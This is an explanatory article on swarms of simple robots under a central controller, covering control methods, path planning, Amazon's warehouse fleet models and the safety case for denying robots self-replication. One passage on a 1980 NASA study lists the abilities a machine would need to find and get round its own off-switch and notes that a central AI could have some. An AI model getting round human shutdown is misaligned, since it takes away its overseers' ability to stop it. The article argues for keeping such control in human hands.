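# Swarms of simple robots under a central AI: how they are controlled, and the case for limiting their reproduction and power

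## What a centrally controlled robot swarm is

A centrally controlled robot swarm is a large group of cheap, weak robots that do one job together, controlled by a single external computer. The robots cannot build more robots or gather their own energy. Engineers have built many machines with one or two of these properties. Combining them all is an attempt to get the usefulness of large numbers without letting the machines multiply or keep running after their owners want them to stop.

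A centrally controlled robot swarm has four defining features. Each robot could do little of the job alone. A central controller outside the robots makes the decisions; this controller is called a central AI if it is a learned or general-purpose system. No robot can copy itself. The robots get their energy from a supply that people run.

In an imaginary example, 10,000 floating robots, each the size of a shoebox, skim algae and litter off a drinking-water reservoir of one square kilometre, so each robot has 100 square metres to cover. A robot has two propellers, a mesh tray, a battery and a radio, but no map. Cameras on masts along the bank track the robots, and a computer in the pump house uses the pictures to work out where each one should go. The batteries last a few hours and charge only at mains-powered docks. A factory in another town builds the robots and replaces broken ones. Real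 fleets on water have been far smaller and organised differently. *Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (2015) describes ten surface robots that steered by their own on-board rules, without a central computer.

### Near relations

If each robot in the reservoir fleet sensed its neighbours and followed a few local rules, such as moving away from crowded water and towards scum, the fleet could work without the pump-house computer. It would then be a self-organising swarm. According to Vásárhelyi (2026) in *Drone swarms*, the operator of a self-organising swarm decides only what the drones should do, and the drones work out among themselves how to do it.

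A single remote-controlled robot also follows decisions made elsewhere. Electronic Design's *Are Safe Robot Swarms Possible?* gives the example of large military aircraft such as the Predator, which crews often fly from the other side of the globe. But a Predator is expensive and capable, and losing it ends the mission, while a swarm of 10,000 reservoir skimmers can lose fifty and keep working.

A fleet of self-driving taxis also has many machines and may have a central dispatcher. But unlike a skimmer, which can do nothing useful without orders, each taxi sees, steers and brakes for itself and could finish its trip if the dispatcher stopped sending orders.

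These boundaries are not sharp. Vásárhelyi counts it as central control both when a ground station sends exact commands during flight and when it prepares the whole flight before take-off. A robot that stores its next ten minutes of commands is a little more independent than one that waits for each motor command, and designers can choose almost any point between the two.

### The dispute over the word "swarm"

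Many roboticists would not call the reservoir fleet a swarm. Şahin's *Swarm Robotics* (2005) proposed a definition of the field in which the desired group behaviour must emerge from local interactions among the robots and between the robots and their surroundings. His criteria add that the robots should have only local sensing and communication. IRIDIA, the artificial-intelligence laboratory of the Université Libre de Bruxelles, states that a robot swarm operates without external infrastructure or any form of centralised control. In The Engineer's *Hive hopes*, the roboticist Alan Winfield gave the example of ants, which have no "brain-ant" directing the rest.

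The definition comes from ants and other social insects. Şahin starts from biological studies that found no central coordination behind these insects' joint work, although their colonies keep going when individuals die, take on very different tasks, and function at many sizes. Roboticists wanted the same properties, so they copied the lack of central coordination that seemed to produce them.

IRIDIA notes that a robot interacting only with neighbours in range has about the same number of them as the swarm grows, provided the swarm gets no denser. A central computer, however, has more to calculate and more messages to send with every robot added.

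The argument from robustness is more mixed. Şahin attributes a swarm's robustness to four things: spare robots that can replace lost ones, coordination that survives the destruction of any part of the system, robots simple enough that they rarely fail, and many sensors whose combined readings reduce noise. Only the coordination depends on having no centre, so the pump-house fleet can have the other three. Its robots may even be simpler, since a self-organising robot needs equipment to detect its neighbours and surroundings and a processor to act on what it detects. The Engineer remarks that Winfield's "simple" robots are in fact complex little machines.

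Zhou and Hunt (2026), in *Facultative Swarming*, observe that most physical swarms of the past two decades had to do without a central controller because the robots' radios were too weak, there were too many robots to plan for, or the work took place underground or in the deep sea, where signals do not carry. On a reservoir with a bank, mains power and a clear view of the water, the only one of these obstacles that remains is the large number of robots.

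*Centralization vs. decentralization in multi-robot sweep coverage with ground robots and UAVs* (2024) compared five ways of organising ground robots to sweep an area, from random wandering to paths fixed in advance. The decentralised methods suffered less from robot failures and improved more as robots were added, but these advantages only made them as good as the more centralised methods, which surprised the researchers. The study tested only one task, though it is similar to skimming a reservoir.

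Writers outside the field use the word "swarm" inconsistently. Electronic Design calls a dozen or more small quadrotors (four-propeller aircraft) flying in formation at the University of Pennsylvania a "swarm", while explaining that external cameras and a central computing system control them. Air & Space's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* says the drones that attacked Russian bases in Syria were not a swarm, because they followed fixed satellite coordinates and could not cooperate. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025) argues that whether a group is a swarm depends on the process behind its behaviour, not on how the behaviour looks. On that view, a visitor watching the skimmers from the bank could not tell whether they were a swarm. Gerardo Beni coined the parent term "swarm intelligence", which by Şahin's account was a buzzword for a class of robotic systems. In *From Swarm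 Intelligence to Swarm Robotics*, Beni himself found the vocabulary that grew out of it "somewhat confusing".

Şahin offered his criteria as measures of how far a system qualifies as a swarm, not as strict requirements. He accepted a global channel that loads a common program into all the robots, as long as nobody uses it to coordinate them. Zhou and Hunt would drop the categories and treat swarming as a mode that a centrally planned fleet enters when its central link takes too many resources or becomes too dangerous to keep. Vásárhelyi has built both kinds and calls them both swarms. A group of simple robots under a central AI is a swarm only in this wider sense, meaning a large group of robots doing one job together.

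### Where the two halves come from

Researchers developed central control of many robots mostly indoors. Zhou and Hunt cite two landmarks, warehouses where one planner routes hundreds of mobile robots and drone fleets that fly in tight formation using motion capture, a system of fixed cameras that measures each drone's position. The Pennsylvania quadrotors are one such fleet.

The move outdoors was driven more by customer demand than by theory. Vásárhelyi recalls that his research group "blindly believed" in decentralised drones as the only future. The group flew 50 to 100 real quadcopters in flocking experiments, simulated up to 5,000, and founded a company in 2015. Large-scale demand for such swarms never arrived, but customers did want light shows, which need many cheap drones in exactly the right places. The largest swarms now flying, in shows and in military operations, are centrally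 controlled, and the technology can handle several thousand drones. Part of the reason, he says, is that drones need less hardware and cost less if they don't have to communicate with their neighbours or make complex decisions. He has a stake in this claim because he runs a drone-show company, but he also spent decades working on decentralised drones.

The limits on copying come from people who wanted machines to copy themselves. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself from surrounding spare parts, following instructions on a tape it carries. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a 1980 NASA summer study that tried to turn the idea into an engineering plan. A 100-ton "seed" factory would land on the Moon, expand using local materials, and then build more factories like itself. The appeal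 was that production could grow without launching more heavy machinery from Earth.

In the same study, the team asked whether people could still "unplug" such a system, but reached no firm conclusion. They thought a machine would need at least four abilities to find and get round its own off-switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs, and rebuilding or rearranging itself. A skimmer has none of these abilities, but a central AI could well have some.

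People had long worried about runaway machines by then. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) trace this worry through writing from every decade from the 1910s on. They credit the first discussion of safeguards for molecule-sized replicators to *Engines of Creation* (1986), by K. Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. They also point out that von Neumann's machine, the lunar factory, Drexler's first design and living cells all carry their complete plans inside them, but that a manufacturing system does not have to. By the end of 1992, Merkle had moved the computing out of the tiny builders and into a single large computer that broadcasts simple instructions. In a passage the book reprints, he called the builders "gutless wonders", barely able to follow an order to move an arm one nanometre to the left. Freitas and Merkle list a smaller and simpler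 builder as the first advantage of this arrangement, which is similar to drone-show operators' reason for using central control. They also call the arrangement "inherently safe", because a builder cannot function on its own.

Merkle's builders still replicate when the computer instructs them to. The skimmers are under a stricter rule, because they cannot replicate even if ordered to. This matches the first layer of protection that Ellery and Eiben propose for machines on the Moon in *To evolve or not to evolve*, which is to deny them self-replication and manufacture them centrally. In a later paper, *Curbing the Fruitfulness of Self-Replicating Machines*, Ellery doubts that people will follow such a rule, since machines that multiply exponentially would be so valuable. This objection concerns the owners' willingness to follow the rule and leaves open whether it would work if they did.

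### Terms from both traditions

Some of the vocabulary comes from robotics and some from the study of replicating machines. The reservoir supplies an example for each term.

| Term | Meaning | On the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| On-board | Located in the robot itself | The battery and the radio |
| Uniform control | Every robot receives the same signal, and the controller cannot address one alone | All 10,000 skimmers hear "turn north" |
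| Addressed control | Each robot receives its own commands | Skimmer 4,117 hears "go to dock 12" |
| Fail-safe state | The condition a robot enters by default when commands or power stop, which designers choose so as to do the least harm | Propellers off, drifting |
| Self-replication | A machine's making a working copy of itself, with whatever the copy needs to make further copies | No skimmer does this |
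| Autoproductive system | A system that people can use to make a duplicate of it, but only with substantial outside help | A workshop printer that prints most of a second printer, which a technician completes |
| Closure | The share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a replicating system can supply for itself | Zero for a skimmer |
| Reproduction number (R) | The average number of working copies one machine makes in its lifetime; unlimited growth needs an R above 1 | Zero |
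| Broadcast architecture | A central computer sends building instructions, and the machines that carry them out never store them whole | Unused, since the skimmers build nothing |
| Vitamin | A part or material that a machine needs for copying or running but can neither make nor find | The radio chip |
| Runaway spread | Growth in the number or reach of machines that continues against the wishes of the people responsible for them | Skimmers multiplying into the next lake |

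### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It applies only to that use, so a safety case for skimmers on a fenced reservoir does not cover the same skimmers on a river.

Such a case is hard to write for self-organising swarms. Winfield told The Engineer that users would need guarantees that a swarm will do the right thing and won't do the wrong thing, and that engineers did not know how to give them because swarms don't follow the rules of normal engineering design. Vásárhelyi's answer is a central planner. When one control logic makes every decision, people can more easily analyse, test and certify what the system does. This argument concerns whether the robots behave correctly, while the case for the four-feature design is mainly about what the robots could do if they or the controller behaved incorrectly.

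A population of machines can grow without limit only if each machine makes, on average, more than one working copy of itself, and copying takes instructions, parts and energy. The robots supply none of these themselves. The central controller or the factory keeps the instructions, the factory makes the parts, and people provide the energy. If the controller or the robots go wrong, people can therefore stop the swarm by cutting off the commands, the parts or the power, and it will never have grown beyond the number of robots they chose to build.

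## How one controller directs many robots

The pump-house computer on the reservoir has to control 20,000 numbers, two for the position of each of its 10,000 skimmers. Uniform control gives it too few choices, because it can only move the whole fleet in one direction and by one distance at a time. With addressed control it can move each skimmer separately, but it then has too many choices to search through to find 10,000 routes without collisions.

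### One signal for every robot

Two robots that receive the same commands stand on a line at positions 0 and 3. The command "right 4" moves them to 4 and 7, and "left 10" then moves them to −6 and −3. They always stay 3 apart because each command adds the same amount u to both positions, and (x₂ + u) − (x₁ + u) = x₂ − x₁. The same is true on a flat surface and for any number of robots. On open water, the computer could therefore move the fleet of skimmers anywhere but could not bring any two of them closer together.

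A wall can make two robots move different distances on the same command. Suppose there is a wall at 5 and the robots start again from 0 and 3. "Right 4" still takes the first robot to 4, but the second hits the wall after two steps and stops at 5. They are now 1 apart instead of 3, and "left 4" moves them to 0 and 1.

A wall across the whole line can only bring the robots closer together, but an obstacle in front of just one robot can also move them farther apart. For example, the robots might start in neighbouring rows of a grid, the first in column 0 and the second in column 3, with a block in column 2 of the first robot's row. The command "Right 4" moves the first robot to column 1, where the block stops it, and the second to column 7, so the gap grows from 3 columns to 6.

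Becker, Habibi and colleagues proved in *Massive Uniform Manipulation* that a single block is enough to control the final position of every robot, however many there are, as long as there is enough free space around it. Their procedure places one robot at a time, using twelve commands for each. It moves the whole group so that the block knocks the chosen robot out of formation, uses the block again to set that robot's column and row in the finished pattern, and then returns the rest of the group to its original position.

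The procedure would be very slow on the reservoir. If the skimmers started in a square of 100 by 100 and had to change places within another square of the same size, the computer would have to send 120,000 commands. By the paper's formula, these could add up to about 10 million body lengths of travel. At one body length a second, the entire fleet would be moving non-stop for 116 days.

Many jobs don't need each robot in a particular place, though, and for these uniform control is efficient. To gather a scattered group, the controller drives the robots against one wall and then against another at right angles to it. To spread them out, it drives them through staggered rows of posts, where each robot bounces left or right by chance. The number of commands doesn't grow with the number of robots, as it would if the controller addressed them one at a time. The controller has to know only where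 the edges of the group are, which takes four numbers.

Becker and colleagues steered 101 Kilobots with a lamp, whose position was the only signal the robots received. Kilobots are three-centimetre robots that shuffle along on two vibrating motors at up to a centimetre a second. Each has one light sensor and a simple program that turns it towards the light. On a whiteboard 1.2 metres square, the robots pushed a weighted object through an S-shaped maze, and in another test they pushed two parts together and delivered the result. Several robots failed in every test because of low batteries, poor calibration or glitches, but the rest still finished each job because no job depended on any particular robot.

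Travel time grew much more slowly than the number of robots. One Kilobot took about nine and a half minutes to cross a maze. In a group of ten, nine robots had arrived after 25 minutes, and in a group of a hundred, ninety had arrived after 35 minutes. These are single runs, so the exact ratios are unreliable. In the largest group, 88 robots arrived within 22 minutes, but the others got stuck behind an obstacle, and the whole group had to back up to free them. A controller that could address robots individually could have sent new orders to the stuck ones alone.

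The team also compared several ways of steering by asking volunteers to push objects with up to eight larger robots. On average, the volunteers finished fastest when all the robots received the same compass direction, and more slowly when they had to address the robots one by one. They lost most of their time switching between robots, which a computer can do almost instantly, so the result doesn't show that a computer would do better with uniform control. The robots had no compass, so each one turned to match the average heading of its neighbours, which means the robots did some of the coordination themselves.

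Uniform control is much harder without a shared direction. If the command is "turn 30 degrees left" rather than "face north", robots that start out facing different ways stay misaligned. Robohub compares lining up ten such robots with flipping a coin until it comes up heads ten times in a row. In two of the eight-robot trials, volunteers steering this way needed almost 40 minutes to push a one-metre object two metres. In theory, one joystick can send the robots to separate places because they turn at slightly different speeds. In practice, according to Becker and colleagues, random disturbances cancel out those differences once there are more than a few tens of robots.

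A controller may not need to see every robot to steer the group. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) examined how people steer large simulated groups when they can see only the group's average position and spread, or only its outline. This matters for very small robots because it is difficult to track thousands of them individually with a camera, and at the smallest scales sensing and control compete for the same communication channel.

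The one-block procedure assumes that the controller can move the robots by an exact distance. Real forces are often too imprecise for that, so Becker, Demaine and colleagues studied a cruder command in *Particle Computation* (2017). It makes every particle slide in one direction until an obstacle or another particle stops it, as in a tilting maze toy. They proved that, for a given set of obstacles, it is NP-hard to decide whether the particles can reach a target arrangement. No known method solves every case without the computing time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Finding the shortest sequence of commands is PSPACE-complete, which they believe is harder still.

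Both results are about worst cases with obstacles the controller can't change, such as the branches of a network of blood vessels. Engineers who can choose the obstacles have an easier task. The same paper gives methods for designing a maze that turns one arrangement of particles into any other, and for building logic gates out of walls and sliding particles, although copying a signal requires some particles that are twice the length of the others. A complex maze can therefore make identical particles behave in very complicated ways under one crude signal.

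### Random responses to a shared score

Two identical robots that start in the same state and in identical surroundings will do the same thing under the same signal unless their motion is partly random. The staggered posts add randomness from outside, while in a method called broadcast control, the control theorist Shun-ichi Azuma and his colleagues put it in the robots themselves.

In this method, the controller measures how well the whole group is doing and sends every robot the same score instead of directions. Each robot takes a small random step, receives the updated score, and returns to where it was. It then moves in the direction of its random step if the score improved, or the opposite way if it got worse. The bigger the change in the score, the further it moves.

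Suppose the robots at 0 and 3 should be at 1 and 5, and the score is the sum of the squared distances to these targets, so lower is better. The starting score is 1 + 4 = 5. Each robot flips a coin and takes one step left or right. Its corrected move is then a quarter of a step for every point by which the score changed. There are four equally likely outcomes:

| Random steps | New score | Change | Positions after the corrected move |
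|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 | −4 | 1 and 4 |
| Both left | 13 | +8 | 2 and 5 |
| First left, second right | 5 | 0 | 0 and 3 |
| First right, second left | 9 | +4 | −1 and 4 |

In the last row, the first robot ends up further from its target even though its own random step was a good one. The other robot's step was worse, and a single score can't show which step caused the problem. On average over the four outcomes, however, the first robot moves half a step to the right and the second moves a full step to the right, which improves both positions. If the robots repeat this many times with steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the group settles into an arrangement that no small change can improve.

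Each robot only has to generate a random number, remember its last step and do a multiplication. The controller doesn't need to address robots individually or work out where each one should go. But the method gets slower as the group grows, because every robot is trying to learn from a score that all the others are changing at the same time. In a swarm of 10,000 skimmers, the effect of one skimmer's random choice on the score would be almost impossible to detect.

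### Robots too small to carry a computer

Uniform control is most useful when a robot can't carry a computer or a power source. The energy a robot can store depends on its volume, so a robot one-tenth as long can store only about a thousandth as much. Shahrokhi and Becker point out in *Object Manipulation and Position Control Using a Swarm With Global Inputs* that robots small enough to travel through the body's passages have no on-board processing or power, so an external signal such as a magnetic field has to control them. Becker and colleagues suggest in *Particle Computation* that for such systems it makes more sense to call the moving objects "particles" and the external machinery "the robot".

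Some of these particles are living cells. Researchers have fed iron to *Tetrahymena pyriformis*, a single-celled organism, magnetised the iron, and steered many cells at once with one magnetic field. Others have used the field of an MRI scanner to guide magnetically responsive bacteria through a network of vessels to deliver a payload. Getting a whole swarm to many different destinations is much harder than getting one particle to its destination. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2017 that experiments such as steering a single bacterium through a tiny maze had not yet dealt with this harder problem.

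Pushing an object with such a swarm is also awkward. Shahrokhi and Becker note that the number of robots touching the object keeps changing, the robots bump into one another, and the group slowly drifts apart, so the controller has to stop and gather it again.

A controller that sends every robot the same signal can still move them separately if they are built to respond to it differently. Engineers have made microscopic magnetic screws that stop turning at different frequencies of the magnetic field, and small robots called MagMites that have different resonant frequencies. By changing the frequency, the controller can move some robots and leave others still. But there are only so many ways to make tiny objects differ from one another, and very few at the scale of molecules. When these run out, each robot needs a receiver to get separate orders.

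### A separate route for each robot

*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) explains that a centralised controller generally collects information from all the robots, solves one planning problem for the whole group, and gives each robot its own instructions. This can produce very good results because the controller can delay one robot to benefit the rest. However, the controller has to be running, within reach of every robot, and fast enough to solve the problem in time.

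Researchers call the problem of routing many robots without collisions multi-agent path finding. In the standard version, the robots move in time steps across a network of linked places, such as the cells of a grid. Each robot has a starting place and a goal, and at every step it either moves to a neighbouring place or waits. Two robots may not be in the same place at the same time, and they may not swap places along a link, because they would meet halfway. A solution is a set of routes that follows these rules and brings every robot to its goal. Planners usually try to minimise either the robots' total travel time or the time at which the last one arrives.

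On a grid, a robot can move up, down, left or right, or wait, so it has five options per step. Two robots have 25 possible combinations, and a hundred robots have 5^100, or about 8 × 10^69, which is more than any computer could check.

Finding a solution is usually manageable. If the robots can travel both ways along every link, known methods can find one, or show that none exists, in a reasonable time even for large groups. Finding the best solution is much harder, and Jingjin Yu and Steven LaValle proved in 2013 that it is NP-hard, whether "best" means the least total travel time or the earliest finish. A planner for a large fleet therefore usually has to settle for good routes.

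Conflict-based search finds the best solution if it has enough time. It first plans the shortest route for each robot as if the others weren't there. If robots A and B would then be in the same cell at step 7, the planner makes two versions of the problem. One version bars A from that cell at step 7, and the other bars B. The planner finds a new route for the barred robot in each version, then always continues with the version whose routes take the fewest steps in total. The first version it reaches that has no conflicts is the best possible plan. The method works well when robots seldom meet, but each conflict can double the number of versions, so thirty conflicts could lead to about a billion of them.

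Priority inheritance with backtracking is faster because it plans only one step ahead and takes the robots in order of priority. For example, a grid might have cells a1, b1 and c1 in its bottom row and a2, b2 and c2 above them. Robot 1, which has the higher priority, is at a1 and has to get to c1. Robot 2 is at b1, directly in the way, and has to get to a1.

The planner begins with Robot 1, whose best next cell is b1. Robot 2 is standing there, so it temporarily inherits Robot 1's priority, and the planner has to find it somewhere to go first. Robot 2's best cell is a1, but moving there would mean swapping places with Robot 1. It can't stay where it is either. That leaves b2 and c1, which are equally far from its goal. The planner picks b2, and Robot 1 moves into b1. From there on nothing is in the way:

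| Step | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a1 | b1 |
| 1 | b1 | b2 |
| 2 | c1 (goal) | a2 |
| 3 | c1 | a1 (goal) |

If Robot 2 had been in a dead end, the planner would have found no cell for it and backtracked, giving up on b1 and trying Robot 1's next-best option, such as waiting.

The total travel time here is 2 + 3 = 5 steps, which is the best possible, but that was partly luck. If the planner had broken the tie the other way and sent Robot 2 to c1, Robot 2 would have been in the way again at the next step and would have needed five steps to reach its goal, for a total of seven. The planner looks only one step ahead, so it couldn't tell which choice was better. The benefit of this method is that the planner considers each robot's options in turn, so for a hundred robots it checks about 500 options per step instead of 8 × 10^69. If every pair of neighbouring cells is part of a loop,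 as in this grid, every robot will eventually reach its goal, though they may not all be at their goals at the same time.

*DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, lists both methods among the most successful until recently, but adds that they are hard to scale up when the model of the robot is realistic. A robot carrying a heavy shelf takes time to turn, speed up and brake, so it doesn't move exactly one cell at every tick of a clock. In 2024, two research groups independently proposed adding machine learning to the search. A trained model predicts which moves are likely to be good, and the search uses those predictions to find routes. This made planning faster and the routes better.

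When it doesn't matter which robot does what, a planner can also stop tracking individual robots. *Random Finite Set Theory and Optimal Control of Large Collaborative Swarms* (Doerr, Linares and colleagues, 2018) describes a swarm by its density, the expected number of robots per unit of area, which can vary from place to place. At one skimmer per 100 square metres, a bay of 30,000 square metres should contain about 300 of them. If algae build up there, the controller can plan for a higher density in the bay without deciding in advance which skimmers will provide it. In the researchers' simulations, which included models of spacecraft, groups controlled this way reached their destinations. The tests did not include physical robots.

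### Amazon's warehouse floors

The largest working example of central control is in Amazon's warehouses. Amazon announced its one-millionth robot in June 2025, in a network of more than 300 sites, and Infobae's *Amazon superó el millón de robots en sus depósitos* (2026) still gave the total as more than a million in October 2026. Each warehouse floor coordinates its own robots, so no single planner directs all of them. A million robots at more than 300 sites averages at most about 3,300 per site, and the imaginary reservoir fleet is three times that size.

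Amazon's basic mobile robots resemble the skimmers. Each one drives under a shelf, lifts it, carries it to a worker and takes it back. A central coordinator assigns the tasks, the company builds the robots in its own factories, and they charge at set places on the floor. Not all of Amazon's million robots work this way. A newer model called Proteus uses its own sensors to move among people. According to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026), many of the other mobile robots work in restricted areas. That makes planning easier, because people are harder to predict than robots.

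The main difficulty on a busy floor is traffic. Hundreds of robots in the same aisles cause jams, deadlocks and waves of stopping and starting, and a small delay in one place can spread. Amazon developed DeepFleet, a set of AI models, to predict this traffic. They are foundation models, which learn general patterns from very large amounts of data so that engineers can adapt them to particular jobs. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination*, they were trained on millions of hours of data from the company's warehouses. The models learn to predict the robots' next actions from records of their past positions, destinations and actions.

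The researchers compared four designs. The robot-centric model processes data about one robot at a time, together with its 30 nearest neighbours and the objects and floor locations around it. The robot-floor model gives each robot information about the entire floor. The image-floor model treats the floor as a picture in which every location is a pixel. The graph-floor model treats it as a network and passes information between connected locations. The researchers tested the models on seven days of data from seven floors that were not used in training. They compared each model's predictions of the next 60 seconds of movement with what the robots had done.

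| Model | Parameters | Training data (robot-hours) | Average position error | Error in predicted congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | about 5 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | about 700,000 | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | about 3 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | about 2 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |

The position error is the average distance between the predicted and the real path, after adjusting for differences in timing. Congestion is the share of travel time that robots lose because others are in the way. If a trip takes 100 seconds but would take 80 on an empty floor, congestion is 20%. With an error of 3.4%, the model would predict about 19.3% or 20.7%. The best model therefore predicts how crowded a floor will be much better than it predicts exactly where each robot will go. Predicting crowding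 may be enough for managing traffic.

The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the models differ in size and in how much data they learned from. Still, they conclude that showing every robot the whole floor is an inefficient use of a model's capacity. The two designs that start from local interactions did well with far fewer parameters. Roboticists who favour self-organising swarms have long built them on local interactions too, but here a central computer calculates all the interactions.

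Local views also help with scale. The robot-centric model makes a separate prediction for each robot, so the computing work grows only in proportion to the size of the fleet. To settle conflicts in the simulation, each robot reserves the locations it is about to use and waits if one is already taken. The image-floor model's computing time depends on the size of the floor, not the number of robots. It takes about 20 milliseconds per step for a grid of 256 by 256 locations, but its predictions were the worst of the four models. The researchers also found that larger models with more data kept improving. They estimate that a graph-floor model with about a billion parameters, some 80 times the size of the one in the table, should train on about 6.6 million recorded episodes, and that the training would take a few weeks on a small cluster of advanced chips.

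It is less clear how much DeepFleet improves a real warehouse. Amazon said in its announcement that the technology would cut the robots' travel time by 10%, but did not explain how it had arrived at the figure. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) called it an estimate. *DeepFleet*, published soon afterwards, reports no such gain. Its experiments test predictions, and the researchers "eventually hope" to use what the models learn for applications beyond simulation. The company's own account in *Amazon using large language models to manage robot fleets* (Durham, 2025) includes the remark "We still have a lot to figure out". By October 2026, Infobae was describing the 10% reduction as already achieved, but was still relying on Amazon's claim.

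A saving that large is possible but would be impressive. If robots lose 20% of their travel time to congestion, better traffic management alone would have to eliminate half of those delays to cut travel time by 10%. Shorter routes and a better choice of robot for each task could provide some of the saving instead. Outsiders can't verify the saving without a published comparison between floors that use DeepFleet and similar floors that don't. The case for central control in warehouses doesn't depend on this saving, since Amazon was already running hundreds of thousands of centrally coordinated robots.

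### Drone shows

A drone show avoids much of the difficulty by doing the planning in advance. Designers draw a series of pictures made of points of light, and software works out each drone's path from one picture to the next, checking that no two drones come too close. Each drone receives its path before take-off and does little more than follow it on schedule during the show. The computer can take all night to work out the paths because they are finished before the show starts.

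The drones in a show are also interchangeable, which makes planning easier. For example, two drones at points 0 and 3 on a line might have to light up points 4 and 5. They leave together, each fly at a constant speed, and arrive together. If the drone at 0 goes to 5 and the drone at 3 goes to 4, they collide. If the drone at 0 goes to 4 and the other goes to 5, the gap between them only shrinks from 3 to 1. The audience sees the same picture either way, so the planner can choose the safe assignment. A warehouse planner has less freedom, because the robot carrying a particular shelf has to take it to the worker who needs it.

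Yu and LaValle showed that when any robot can take any goal, a computer can find the plan that finishes earliest, and the computing time grows only moderately with the size of the problem. This is one reason a show with thousands of drones can be easier to plan than a warehouse with far fewer robots.

A precomputed plan works only if the designers know in advance what the robots will have to do. A drone show is the same every time except for the wind, and a drone can correct for a gust by steering back to its path. The pump-house computer could plan the skimmers' trips to the docks this way, but not their work, because it can't predict in the morning where the algae will drift by afternoon.

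## How much computing each robot must carry

Since the skimmers need new orders all day, their designers must decide which computing each robot does on board and which the pump house does. Moving computing off the robots makes them lighter and cheaper, but the data for every decision must then travel by radio, which takes time and uses link capacity and battery charge.

### Delay

A robot keeps moving while it waits for an answer from the central controller. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the round-trip time, which includes sending the sensor reading, making the decision and returning the command. If the round trip takes 200 milliseconds, a robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 0.4 metres before the command arrives, and two such robots heading towards each other get 0.8 metres closer. A skimmer moving at 0.3 metres a second covers only 6 centimetres in that time, less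 than its own length.

A robot that has to wait for the central controller before braking can hit something that an on-board circuit would have let it avoid. Suppose a wheeled robot travelling at 2 metres a second detects a person's foot 1.2 metres ahead and can brake at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 1 metre to stop. If an on-board circuit reacts in 20 milliseconds, the robot travels 4 centimetres before it brakes and stops 16 centimetres short of the foot. If the robot has to wait 200 milliseconds for the central controller, it travels 40 centimetres before it brakes and hits the foot at about 0.9 metres a second.

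Balancing leaves even less time to react. A two-wheeled robot with its centre of mass 20 centimetres above the axle behaves roughly like a broom standing on its handle. If it leans by 2 degrees and nothing corrects it, the lean is still about 2 degrees after 10 milliseconds, but 4.3 degrees after 200 milliseconds and more than 16 degrees after 400. If the signal to and from the controller took 200 milliseconds, the lean would more than double before the correction arrived.

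The average delay can also be short even when some delays are dangerously long. If 1,000 robots each exchange ten messages a second with the controller, and one message in a thousand takes two seconds, ten messages are badly late every second. A robot moving at 2 metres a second travels 4 metres while waiting for one of them.

### Bandwidth, energy and cost

The amount of data depends mostly on whether the robots send pictures. If 1,000 robots each send video at 2 megabits a second, the network has to carry 2 gigabits a second. If each robot instead sends a 100-byte position report ten times a second, the total is 8 megabits a second, 1/250 as much. For 10,000 skimmers, the totals would be 20 gigabits and 80 megabits a second. The reservoir's skimmers don't have to send video because its cameras are on masts along the bank, where cables can carry the pictures.

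A robot saves energy by sending data only if transmitting it takes less energy than processing it on board. Suppose a robot's radio uses 100 nanojoules per bit. Sending a 2-megabyte photograph, which is 16 million bits, then takes 1.6 joules. If a 5-watt on-board processor needs two seconds to analyse the photograph, it uses 10 joules, so the robot should send it. If the processor needs only a fifth of a second, it uses 1 joule, so the robot should analyse the photograph itself.

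The cost of on-board hardware grows with the fleet. Adding a $30 computer to each of 10,000 skimmers would cost $300,000, and most of those computers would be idle much of the time. The robots can instead share a central computer, which serves whichever ones need it.

A central program is also easier to update, since there is only one copy to change. If each skimmer carried its own program, one that missed an update might follow old traffic rules while its neighbours followed new ones. A faulty update to the central program, however, affects the whole fleet at once.

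### What has to stay on board

A function has to run on the robot if it can't wait for a round trip to the central AI, or if it has to work without a link. Even a slow robot needs its fail-safe state on board, because it has to work when the link is down.

| Function | How long it can wait | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Balance or level flight | Hundredths of a second | On-board |
| Collision stop | Tenths of a second at most, for a fast robot | On-board |
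| Fail-safe state | Has to work without a link | On-board |
| Recognising objects in pictures | Often a second or more | Either, depending on the network and the battery |
| Assigning tasks and planning routes | Seconds to minutes | Off-board |
| Learning from the whole fleet's records | Hours or days | Off-board |

The least computing a robot needs for these functions depends on how easily it can stop. A skimmer's fail-safe state needs little more than a timer that switches off the propellers when no valid command has arrived for a few seconds. A drone can't safely switch off its propellers in mid-air. It has to land, so it needs to keep its balance and judge its height without help.

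### Tests with drones at Cornell

*To Centralize or Not To Centralize* (Hu, Bruno and colleagues, 2018) compared central and individual decisions at Cornell University, using twelve small drones and a cluster of ten servers. The jobs included following routes and recognising people, buildings and trees. In the centralised version, a server took each job in turn, ruled out drones without the right sensors, and chose among the rest by location and battery charge. In the distributed version, each drone took the first job on a shared list that its own sensors and battery could handle. If two drones chose the same job, the quicker one got it and the other tried again.

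With twelve drones, the server assigned jobs about as quickly as the drones chose them, and it matched drones to jobs better because it had information about all of them. In simulations of larger swarms, central assignment sometimes took longer than the job itself with 1,000 drones, and most jobs had a long wait with 10,000 or more. Messages between the servers and the drones took about a third of the time, and checking the swarm's state and choosing drones took the rest. In a further rough simulation, faster networking and several schedulers working in parallel removed much of the delay.

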